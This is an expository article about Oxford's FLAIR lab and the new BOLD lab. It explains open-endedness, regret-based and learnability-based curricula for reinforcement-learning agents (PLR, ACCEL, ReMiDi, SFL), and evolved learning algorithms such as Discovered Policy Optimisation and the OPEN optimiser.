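# Open-endedness and automated scientific discovery at Oxford's FLAIR lab

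## The lab, and what open-endedness and automated discovery mean

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing artefacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human technology is another. The term "open-endedness" became prominent in research on artificial life and evolution in the 1990s. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up, because a program that sets itself new problems could keep improving after people run out of problems to give it. In the closely related field of automated scientific discovery, software proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the experiment, and reports the result.

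The Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR), a group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford, works on both open-endedness and automated discovery. Its members generate training tasks for learning programs and use automatic search to find new learning algorithms. They also collaborated on The AI Scientist, a system that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024.

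### FLAIR and its director

Jakob Foerster, an associate professor, leads the lab. He joined the department in the autumn of 2021, according to his staff profile, the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*, so FLAIR can be no older than that. He had already taken his doctorate at Oxford, where he helped to establish deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several neural networks learn side by side and each must cope with the others' changing behaviour. After the doctorate, he worked at Facebook AI Research in California. There, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Jakob Foerster*, he developed the problem of zero-shot coordination, which asks how a program can cooperate with a partner it has never trained with.

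In September 2024 Foerster went back to the same organisation, now called FAIR and part of Meta, to help build a team on multi-agent approaches to general intelligence. He kept his Oxford post. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Deep RL and the future of AI*, he said that running a big lab left him little room to go deep into any single problem, and that he wanted to support open science at a place with large resources because he dislikes "the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies". On his web page, he describes the split between the two jobs as 50/50. A paper with his name on it may therefore be Oxford work, Meta work or both, and readers can tell which group led it only from the affiliations and contributions listed on that paper.

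On the same page, Foerster begins his research interests with the question of what to do when human data runs out but computers keep getting faster. The lab tries to answer this question in much of its work on open-endedness.

### BOLD

Since the summer of 2026 FLAIR has been part of a larger lab, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). Foerster leads it from Oxford, with University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London as partners. The British government announced BOLD on 23 June in *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, along with a second lab, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR). David Barber of UCL leads SOFAIR, which will develop open-source models for widely available hardware.

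BOLD brings together five existing groups: FLAIR, WhiRL, DARK, AIRL and LASP (University of Oxford, *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*). WhiRL is Shimon Whiteson's group at Oxford. DARK and LASP are at UCL, where Tim Rocktäschel and Laura Toni are the BOLD leads. AIRL is Antoine Cully's robotics group at Imperial. The academic leads intend to run their groups as a single lab, not just divide a grant, because they think some questions are too big for a group with one professor.

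The two labs share up to £60 million over six years. The government had first planned one lab and £40 million. UKRI, the national research funding body, will give each lab about £8 million at first and release the rest only after an assessment in the autumn of 2026, so most of the money is not yet certain. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* gives BOLD's funding as £30 million, which is half of the maximum and not guaranteed. The government has also promised access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026).

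The chip maker AMD has signed a memorandum of understanding with BOLD for up to £5 million of additional compute over the lab's first eighteen months, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*. In its own announcement, AMD says only that it "is exploring" the collaboration, so the £5 million is an upper limit on an offer, not a grant.

Foerster argues for BOLD on the grounds that Britain cannot outspend the largest technology companies and should look for different ways of building AI. BOLD has three research programmes. The first looks for alternatives to backpropagation, the procedure that nearly all current training uses to work out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. The second concerns robots and other physical systems that must learn from little data. The third, which is closest to automated discovery, will train AI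 systems to work with people, including as "co-scientists" that help a research team generate ideas and test hypotheses. This is less ambitious than The AI Scientist because people stay in the team. BOLD also promises to release its training software, model weights and benchmarks openly.

### Agents, rewards and loops

Most of FLAIR's work starts from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and today it is almost always a neural network. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward, usually in the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at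 step t. The number γ is slightly below 1, which makes early rewards count more than late ones.

An agent in a maze might get a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. At first it wanders. When it happens to reach the exit, the algorithm makes the actions that led there a little more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the agent walks straight out, though nobody has shown it the way. But it may have learned only this maze, and it can fail in a slightly different one.

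A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. A program executes what the model writes, such as a search, a command or a piece of code, and returns the result to the model as new text. The model can then correct its code or try something else. Such an agent can do a good deal of useful work without further changes to the model's weights.

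The inner loop trains one model with a given algorithm. The outer loop changes the algorithm based on the results and starts the training again. In an ordinary lab, a researcher runs the outer loop by hand. She might see that the agent has stopped improving, reduce the size of the weight updates or rewrite the update rule, and wait for the next run to finish. A program can take over her part, but testing ten thousand changes takes ten thousand complete training runs.

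For a long time this put such searches out of reach of universities. Reinforcement learning was slow because the environment ran on a computer's ordinary processor and the neural network on its graphics chip, with data passing between them at every step. Newer software, especially the JAX framework, lets researchers run both on the graphics chip. Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that experiments at academic scale now run around 1,000 times faster, and that researchers can use a few chips to answer questions that used to need a data centre. The figure is his own estimate, but the speedup explains why a university group could work on the outer loop.

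### A definition of open-endedness

"Keeps producing new things" is too loose a definition to test. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed an exact one in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. All eight researchers were at Google DeepMind and the paper is not FLAIR's, although one, Rocktäschel, is now among BOLD's leaders.

Their definition has a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of artefacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which may be pictures, programs, policies or papers. The observer has seen the artefacts up to time t and uses them to predict a later one, X_T. Write L(t, T) for the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

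- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stops learning at any moment, a still less predictable artefact always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). The more of the history the observer has seen, the better the prediction of any given later artefact.

The observer must fix the measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system. That choice determines which features of an artefact the observer tries to predict, and therefore what counts as interesting. For example, an observer reading physics papers would not try to predict the font.

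### Noise, chess and science

Hughes and colleagues use two examples of a television to show why their definition requires both novelty and learnability. A television showing random static lacks novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the static, and every future picture is then equally unpredictable. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary channel, the observer continues to be surprised, but learnability fails because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

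A small change to the noise generator, however, exposes a problem with the definition. If each artefact is the previous one plus a fresh random number with mean zero and variance σ², the best prediction of X_T is the last value seen, and its expected squared error is σ²(T − t). This error grows with T, so the sequence is novel, and shrinks as t grows, so the sequence is learnable. The definition therefore counts a random walk as open-ended for ever, even though it contains nothing to discover. One could reply that no sensible observer would care about the position of a random walker. That may be right, but it means that whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the choice of observer. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues prioritise human observers, who want artefacts of value to people.

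In chess, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An engine that learns by playing against itself passes through a series of policies in training, which can be treated as its artefacts. Hughes and colleagues mainly discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, but place self-play in chess in the same class. The policies are novel to an expert because they contain winning moves that professionals would hardly ever play, and learnable because people who study the program's games get better at beating it. An average player eventually can't follow the policies, and for that player the system stops being open-ended. An oracle that already knew perfect play, and judged each policy only by its results against perfect play, would never find anything novel.

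All of this applies to an engine that is still training. A finished engine with frozen weights draws its games from a fixed distribution, so it isn't open-ended, for the same reason that the static isn't. Hughes and colleagues argue the same about language models trained on a fixed dataset, because an observer able to model the dataset would eventually have nothing left to learn from the model. The model may still look open-ended to a human, whose memory is small compared with the internet.

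A system may pass the test for open-endedness only for a limited time. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, and an automatic curriculum chose the tasks from which the agent could learn most. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended over that period. They attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network. Passing also doesn't mean that a system has explored its whole domain. Other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat strong Go programs built on the same principles as DeepMind's.

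Human science is the clearest example of open-endedness. Here the artefacts are one lab's papers, and the observer is a research student at another lab. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and present-day particle physics harder still. Reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones. Science stays open-ended only as long as people can compress what they know into a form they can remember and teach, because a student who has forgotten what a derivative is will learn little from an article on the chain rule.

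Real science does not quite satisfy the strict conditions, since a single misleading paper can leave its reader worse at predicting the next one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their learnability condition is severe and offer a weaker one, under which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make prediction worse. For anyone who wants to automate science, a more serious gap is that neither condition requires findings to be true, so a lab could meet both by publishing coherent and increasingly surprising made-up results. Hughes and colleagues do expect the kind of open-ended system they have in mind to test its knowledge against a source of evidence, but their definition does not require it.

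They argue more broadly that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and that training on ever larger amounts of passively collected data will not produce one. They propose combining open-ended search with language models, which have learned from human writing some sense of what people find interesting and can steer the search toward it. This is a position paper with no experiments, and it devotes a section to the dangers of such systems. Still, the proposal describes fairly well what FLAIR and others have since tried to build.

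### Three things to automate

People usually choose the tasks an agent trains on, but a program can choose them instead. The program tracks the agent's performance and picks or builds environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for it, without changing the learning algorithm. The agent's score in environments it has never seen is a fairly clear test of success. A language model can also choose the tasks. In Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the video game Minecraft, the model proposes the next task, revises its code until the task succeeds and stores the working code for later use.

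When the design of the algorithm is automated, a program rather than a researcher varies the update rule, or the quantity that training tries to minimise, and keeps the variants that produce better agents. Learning part of the algorithm from data in this way is called meta-learning. Judging a learned rule takes more care than judging an agent, because the rule may do well only on the tasks that guided the search, so its inventors have to test it on others.

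In the most ambitious case, a language-model agent carries out the whole research process. It decides what to investigate, writes the code, runs the experiments, interprets the results and writes the paper. Any new algorithm is only part of the output, and no single score measures the rest. Somebody has to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment tested it and whether the paper is an honest account of what happened.

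Foerster's 2025 publications, as listed in the bibliographic database entry *Jakob N. Foerster*, include *Imagined Autocurricula* on training tasks, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* on learning algorithms, and *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* on agents that do research. These three kinds of work can be combined. A research agent can propose a new learning algorithm, which trains a policy on tasks that another program has generated. An error at any of these steps can end up in the finished paper.

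## 2021–2024: Generating training tasks for reinforcement-learning agents

An agent that trains on a fixed set of mazes can score well by memorising them. If the exit of one maze is always down the second turn on the left, an agent that has learned only to take that turn gets the same reward as one that has learned to search. Researchers call a single configuration of an environment, such as one maze, a level. They measure the problem by the generalisation gap, which is the agent's average score on the training levels minus its average score on unseen levels.

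Reinforcement-learning agents benefit from training on more levels. Domain randomisation draws a new level at random for every attempt, but many random levels are trivial or impossible, so the agent learns little from them. A program that instead searches for the levels where the agent scores worst tends to find ones that nobody could solve, such as a maze with the exit walled off.

In 2020 Michael Dennis of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design, which gives the program that generates levels a better target. The researchers leave some features of the environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and the program fills them in during training to create levels. Training becomes a two-player game in which the agent's goal is to maximize its score and the program's goal is to maximize the agent's regret, which is the gap between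 the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score.

### Regret and minimax regret

Write θ for a level, π for the agent's policy and U_θ(π) for the total reward that the policy can expect on that level, with later rewards discounted. If π*_θ is the best policy for the level, then

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π).

Here are three mazes and two policies, with invented scores:

| Maze | Best possible score | Score of policy 1 | Regret of policy 1 | Score of policy 2 | Regret of policy 2 |
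|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Winding corridor | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the score would always give policy 1 the walled-off maze. Regret there is zero because no policy could do better, so a generator that maximises regret picks the corridor, where policy 1 falls furthest short of the best possible score.

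A minimax regret policy is one whose worst regret over all levels is as small as possible:

π_MMR ∈ arg min_π max_θ Regret_θ(π).

Policy 1 has a slightly higher average score than policy 2, 0.40 against 0.38. But its worst regret is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for policy 2, so the minimax rule selects policy 2. Dennis and his colleagues showed that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent follows a minimax regret policy. Nobody has shown that training must reach such an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) concede in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that their own methods also lack this guarantee.

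Regret is also hard to compute in practice because it requires the best policy for each level, and training would be unnecessary if that policy were already known. PAIRED, the algorithm from 2020, therefore trains a second agent and estimates regret by how much the second agent outperforms the first. A third network learns to build levels that increase this difference. That network is hard to train because it places many walls before receiving feedback on whether the level is good.

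### Prioritized Level Replay

Choosing levels turned out to be easier than building them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used an ordinary random generator to make the levels and a selection method only to choose which ones the agent should play again. All three researchers worked at Facebook AI Research and University College London (UCL). Foerster appears only in the acknowledgements, so this is not FLAIR work, though much of FLAIR's later work builds on it.

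Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) repeats four steps:

1. Choose at random between a new level and one that the agent has already played.
2. Play the level and update the policy. The agent also has a value function V, which predicts the reward still to come from each state s. The prediction error at step t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).
3. Give the level the score S = (1/T) Σₜ |Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ|. This is the average size of the prediction errors over an attempt of T steps, where λ sets how much weight errors further ahead receive.
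4. Rank the levels by score. When replaying, draw from (1 − ρ)·P_S + ρ·P_C. P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), and P_C to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level.

For the sixteen video games of the Procgen benchmark, Jiang and his co-authors set both β and ρ to 0.1. With that β, the second-ranked level gets 1/1,024 of the first's weight, so sampling from P_S nearly always gives the top level. Sampling from P_C returns the agent to levels it hasn't played recently, whose scores date from an older version of the policy. The method helped only when they used both P_S and P_C.

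Large prediction errors should mark levels at the edge of the agent's ability, because the errors persist only on levels that it sometimes solves. Its predictions are accurate on levels it has mastered, where it reliably succeeds. They are also accurate on levels far too hard for it, at least when reward comes only at the goal, because the predicted and actual rewards are both zero.

The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on unseen levels. Averaged over the sixteen games, agents trained with PLR scored 28% higher than those trained with uniform sampling, with significant gains in ten games. The score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish, but only from 1.7 to 1.8 in Dodgeball. UCB-DrAC, an existing method that alters the images the agent sees, did about as well as PLR, and combining the two beat uniform sampling by 76%. In one family of grid mazes, an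 agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on unseen mazes than an agent trained on levels sampled uniformly from all of the roughly four billion.

### Learning from fewer levels

PLR worked but had no theory behind it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one by treating PLR as a game with two teachers, one generating levels and the other selecting from them. The lead authors were at UCL, Facebook and Berkeley, and Foerster listed Facebook as his affiliation.

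Their theorem bounds the harm done by training on random levels. If scores lie between B⁻ and B⁺ and a share p of training uses the levels with the highest regret, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound is 1 at p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.2 at p = 0.9 and to 0 at p = 1.

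Robust PLR therefore updates the agent's policy only on selected levels. The agent still plays random levels, but only so that they can be scored. Robust PLR also replaces the old score with a closer approximation to regret. One option, positive value loss, counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted. Another, MaxMC, takes the agent's highest return on the level and subtracts the value function's prediction.

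After 250 million training steps, the average score over eight kinds of unfamiliar maze was 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.5 for PLR and 0.6 for robust PLR. Robust PLR reached 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many policy updates as PLR had in 250 million. In a car-racing game, robust PLR made half as many updates as PLR but beat it in tests on copies of twenty Formula 1 tracks.

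These gains from selecting levels depend on useful levels being rare among the randomly generated ones. The maze generator in these tests could place up to 25 wall blocks. When the researchers raised the limit to 50, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after about 500 million steps, so the comparison showed little difference between the methods.

### ACCEL

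Random search may almost never produce a useful level when the space of possible levels is large. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues therefore edited levels that had already proved useful. The seven authors, including Foerster, worked at Meta, Oxford, UCL and Berkeley, and Meta funded the research.

Their method, ACCEL, can start with an empty room. After the agent trains on a level with high estimated regret, the program makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it. If the estimated regret is high, the program saves the level for later training. This works only if small edits usually cause small changes in regret. The levels get harder as the agent improves, though no rule requires them to become more complex.

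The researchers tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, in which an attempt could last over 5,000 steps, ten times longer than in training. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53% of the mazes and agents trained with PLR solved 25%, while those trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping your left hand on the wall until you reach the exit. These agents had learned a general procedure, since the rule works in any maze whose walls all connect.

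In a second test, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best achievable score, almost three times PLR's score, but it solved only 12% of a set of extremely difficult terrains, compared with 1% for PLR.

An earlier evolutionary system, POET, had also produced terrain of this difficulty, using a population of agents on a large computing cluster. ACCEL needed one graphics card and under 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, though the paper's introduction gives a figure ten times lower. But POET trains a specialist for each terrain, while ACCEL trains one generalist. The ACCEL agents seldom succeeded on six terrains that POET's specialists had solved, although agents from nine of ten training runs solved at least one of the six in 100 attempts.

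### When regret stops the learning

By 2024 Oxford researchers were finding faults in the approach. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that learning can stop even when regret is measured perfectly. Five of the seven authors, including Foerster, were at Oxford.

Suppose an agent stands at a T-junction and can't see which side the goal is on. It gets 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, for an average of 0, but a policy that knew the answer would get 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1, and training can't lower it. If the reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, regret there can never exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will keep producing T-junctions forever and the agent will never learn ordinary mazes. The agent's policy still counts as a minimax regret policy,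 because its worst-case regret can't be reduced.

The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, runs the game in rounds. Once the agent has reached minimax regret, the method freezes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise on the levels chosen so far. It then removes those levels, along with any others the agent can't distinguish from them, and starts a new game on the rest. Each round keeps the earlier guarantee and can lower, but not raise, the worst regret on the remaining levels.

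Beukman and colleagues tried this in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for ten times the stakes. Even when given the true regret, robust PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and then failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi solved every level where the correct lever was visible. With a simulated four-legged robot, ReMiDi scored 257 on average, compared with −50 for robust PLR.

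They had designed these tests to expose the fault, which they note had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing methods never measured regret accurately enough for the fault to appear.

### Sampling for learnability

Later that year, *No Regrets* (2024), by Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, all at Oxford, showed how inaccurate the estimates were. It examined the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored for training in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses a laser range sensor to find its way past obstacles. With the MaxMC score, the agent on average already solved PLR's stored levels 84% of the time and ACCEL's 97% of the time, so much of the training went on levels it had already mastered.

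The MaxMC formula suggests how this happens. Suppose an agent always solves a level and scores 1, but its value function predicts 0.6 based on partial views. The estimated regret is then 0.4, although the true regret is zero. If the agent has never solved a solvable level, its best score is 0 and the prediction is about 0, so the estimated regret is about 0 even though the true regret is not. Rutherford and colleagues also suspect that poor value predictions are the root cause.

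They replaced the estimate with a score called learnability, which needs no value function. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. A level that the agent solves in 19 of 20 attempts scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. One that it solves in 10 of 20 scores 0.25, the maximum, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier derived the formula for two simple learning settings.

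Sampling for Learnability (SFL) selects training levels directly by their learnability. In JaxNav, the current agent tries 5,000 random levels after every 50 policy updates. SFL keeps the 100 with the highest learnability and trains the agent on those until the next round. Their average learnability was 0.22, compared with 0.02 or less for the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored.

To compare the trained agents, the researchers sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and found the small percentage on which each agent did worst. They reran each agent on those levels so that one unlucky attempt would not count against it. The methods performed similarly across all 10,000 levels, but SFL did clearly better on each agent's worst levels, both in JaxNav and in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes.

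In single-robot JaxNav, a method given near-perfect regret values and only solvable levels did as well as SFL. This suggests that regret was still a good target there, and that the problem was estimating it. But no practical system has the information this method was given. When the method could also draw unsolvable levels, it did badly because it could not distinguish them from levels the agent had not solved yet.

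SFL ignores both kinds. A solvable level that the agent never solves scores zero, just like an impossible one, so it isn't selected until training on other levels has improved the agent enough that it can sometimes solve it. The method also assumes a predictable environment in which each attempt either succeeds or fails. It still relies on random generation to find usable levels, the weakness ACCEL was meant to fix.

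### Fast simulators, Craftax and Kinetix

With JAX, trying 5,000 levels to choose 100 takes little computing time, though it would once have been wasteful. The simulator can play hundreds of levels in parallel on the graphics processor, and Rutherford and colleagues report that experiments that used to take weeks now finish in a few hours. For SFL, playing the extra levels generally took much less time than updating the network. Robust PLR was 80% slower than SFL in single-robot JaxNav.

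The lab has written much of this software itself. JaxMARL (2023) provides multi-agent environments, and JaxUED (2024) implements the level-selection methods. JAX's speed gains apply only to environments rewritten for it, and there are still few of these.

Craftax, which Michael Matthews, Beukman and colleagues released in 2024, is a harder test that runs at the same speed. They first rewrote Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, to run up to 250 times faster. An ordinary learning algorithm could then play a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics card, and it reached about 90% of the maximum reward. The full Craftax adds dungeon floors, monsters and equipment like those in the game NetHack. It tests exploration, memory and long-term planning in a world that differs on every attempt. Matthews and colleagues tried existing methods on it, including unsupervised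 environment design, but these made little progress.

Researchers later used the easier version to study how little experience an agent needs. In 2025 an agent built by Antoine Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind passed the human score of 65% of the maximum reward after only one million steps. It practised partly inside a model of the game that it had learned.

In Kinetix, also from 2024, Matthews, Beukman, Chris Lu and Foerster moved from variations on one game to a broad range of physical tasks. Each scene contains shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent must bring a green shape into contact with a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Walking, grasping and simple video games all fit this description. The researchers generated tens of millions of scenes and used SFL to choose among them. The resulting agent solved some human-designed scenes it had never seen. With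 a little extra training on a particular scene, it did much better than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some scenes on which ordinary training failed completely.

Kinetix still needs a hand-programmed simulator. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), one of Foerster's later papers, applies PLR to worlds generated by a neural network trained on recorded data. The method stores these worlds and chooses which to replay based on prediction error and time since last use, much as PLR did with video-game levels. Researchers have since applied the idea to generated research tasks for language-model agents.

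## 2022–2025: Learning algorithms found by evolution and meta-learning

From 2022, FLAIR searched automatically for learning algorithms as well as training tasks. The researchers replaced one part of an existing algorithm with a small neural network, which the outer loop then adjusted.

Write φ for the weights of the small network. In the inner loop, an agent starts from random weights and trains for K updates under the algorithm that φ defines, ending with a policy π_K. The outer loop looks for the φ that maximises

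F(φ) = E[total reward of π_K],

which is the final score averaged over random starts.

### Evolution strategies

The usual way to maximise a function like F is to compute its gradient, which measures how much F would change with a small change in each weight. Backpropagation can in principle do this through all K updates, but it must store every intermediate state of the run, and the derivatives can explode as they pass back through successive updates. Researchers therefore usually cut the calculation short. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), such methods often go back through only tens of iterations, while solving the underlying problem from scratch may take 100,000 to over a million. The shortened calculation is biased because it misses effects that appear only later in training. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) recommends black-box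 methods when the derivatives explode.

Evolution strategies are black-box methods that need only the final score. FLAIR uses the version from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It rests on an identity in which ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the perturbation:

∇_φ E[F(φ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(φ + σε) · ε].

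The right-hand side contains no derivative of F, so a program can estimate it by trial:

1. Draw several random vectors ε, and for each one form two variants of the algorithm, φ + σε and φ − σε.
2. Train a new agent from start to finish with each variant and record its final score.
3. Average the perturbations, weighted by the scores, to estimate the gradient.
4. Move φ a small step in that direction and start again.

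Suppose φ is a single number, 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 1. If the agent trained with 0.6 scores 10 and the agent trained with 0.4 scores 8, the estimated slope is (10 − 8)/(2 × 0.1) = 10, so φ should increase.

These estimates are noisy, and each step takes many training runs. But the runs are independent, so a graphics chip can do many at once. Evolution also appears to find better algorithms. Jackson and colleagues (2024) found in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it often beat gradients computed through part of the run.

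### PPO's clipping and the drift function

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) applied evolution strategies to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most popular reinforcement-learning algorithms. FLAIR led the work, and four of the six authors worked on it there. One of the others, Luke Metz, was at Google Brain.

PPO depends on two quantities. The ratio r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage A is how much better the action turned out than the old policy's average from the same state. PPO maximises the average of

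min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip moves any r outside the range to the nearest end of it. Here ε is a fixed setting, often 0.2, and not a random vector. For an action with A = 1, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2. Beyond that the objective stays at 1.2, so the agent gains nothing by making the action still more likely. For A = −1, it gains nothing by pushing r below 0.8. The limit is there because large changes to the policy make training unstable.

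Clipping is only one way to limit the change. In *Mirror Learning* (2022), Kuba, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Foerster described a whole family of algorithms that maximise the expected advantage minus a penalty, the drift function. PPO belongs to this family, and its drift for a single action is

ReLU((r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))·A),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At r = 1.5 and A = 1 the drift is 0.3, and 1.5 − 0.3 gives the same 1.2 as before.

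A valid drift function is never negative, equals zero when the policy hasn't changed, and has zero slope at that point. Any algorithm with such a drift function provably never makes the policy worse and eventually reaches the best possible return. The proof assumes that each update is solved exactly, but real agents use sampled data and a few gradient steps. It also doesn't show which valid drift function gives the best policy after a fixed amount of training, so Lu and colleagues searched for one by experiment.

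### Training a network to replace the drift

Their network takes eight inputs built from r and A, such as (1 − r)², (1 − r)·A and log(r)·A. All eight are zero when r = 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its output there is also zero. The researchers then subtract one millionth from the output and apply ReLU, which makes the function non-negative everywhere and flat around r = 1. The result is therefore a valid drift function whatever weights evolution finds.

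They also added PPO's drift to the network's output before the final ReLU, so the search started close to PPO. If PPO had been the best choice, the network could have learned to add nothing.

The main version, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), trained only on Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax. Its hidden layer had 128 neurons. The search used a population of 32 for 672 generations, or about 21,500 complete training runs of 30 million steps each. It took two days on one machine with four graphics cards.

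The researchers also started a search from scratch, without PPO's drift, and ran it for two days on 350 accelerator chips across several Brax environments. The network learned something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and it performed much worse than LPO. Most of LPO's performance may therefore come from the hand-designed algorithm it started with, though the researchers thought longer training might let the from-scratch version catch up.

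### The formula for Discovered Policy Optimisation

Lu and colleagues plotted how LPO's objective changed with r for different advantages and found two consistent differences from PPO. They then wrote a formula by hand that reproduces both:

f(r, A) = ReLU((r − 1)A − α·tanh((r − 1)A/α)) if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = ReLU(log(r)A − β·tanh(log(r)A/β)) if A < 0

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. They called the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation. Its initials are the same as those of direct preference optimisation, an unrelated method for training language models on human preferences.

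The table compares the two drift functions at three points, with ε = 0.2 for PPO. The slope is the rate at which the whole objective, r·A minus the drift, rises with r. A positive slope means training makes the action more likely.

| r | A | PPO drift | PPO slope | Discovered drift | Discovered slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
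| 0.5 | −1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

For the last row, log(0.5) × (−1) is 0.693, and 0.693 − 0.6 × tanh(0.693/0.6) is about 0.20.

The first two rows show what the researchers call cautious optimism. PPO stops reinforcing a good action once r reaches 1.2, while the new formula keeps reinforcing it, but less as r grows. The new formula also gives less weight to extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors. At r = 3, the slope is 0.42 for A = 1 but 0.03 for A = 3.

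In the last row, the action did badly and the new policy has already halved its probability. PPO leaves the probability there. The discovered formula pushes it back up, which the researchers call rollback. For A = −1, the push changes direction at about r = 0.56. An action that looks bad early in training therefore still gets tried often enough for the agent to find out whether it was misjudged. Agents trained with LPO or the formula kept their choices more varied than PPO agents did, without the extra reward for randomness that some algorithms add.

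Both LPO and the formula beat PPO in most of the Brax environments tested, over ten random seeds and with settings chosen for PPO. The formula did as well as the network and can be added to existing PPO code in a few lines. Lu and colleagues warn that the search may have exploited details of Brax's version of PPO, which is built for speed rather than for learning from little data.

### OPEN, a learned optimiser

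PPO defines the objective, and a separate optimiser turns the gradient of that objective into changes to the agent's weights. Most researchers use Adam, a hand-designed optimiser not made for reinforcement learning. In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024), Goldie, Lu and colleagues replaced Adam with a learned optimiser called OPEN. Chris Lu of FLAIR proposed the project. Alexander Goldie, who belonged to both FLAIR and Whiteson's Oxford group, WhiRL, ran all the experiments.

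OPEN is designed to address three difficulties. An agent's training data changes as its behaviour changes. Its network can gradually lose the ability to learn new things, often as neurons become inactive. The agent may also settle on a mediocre strategy without exploring enough to find a better one.

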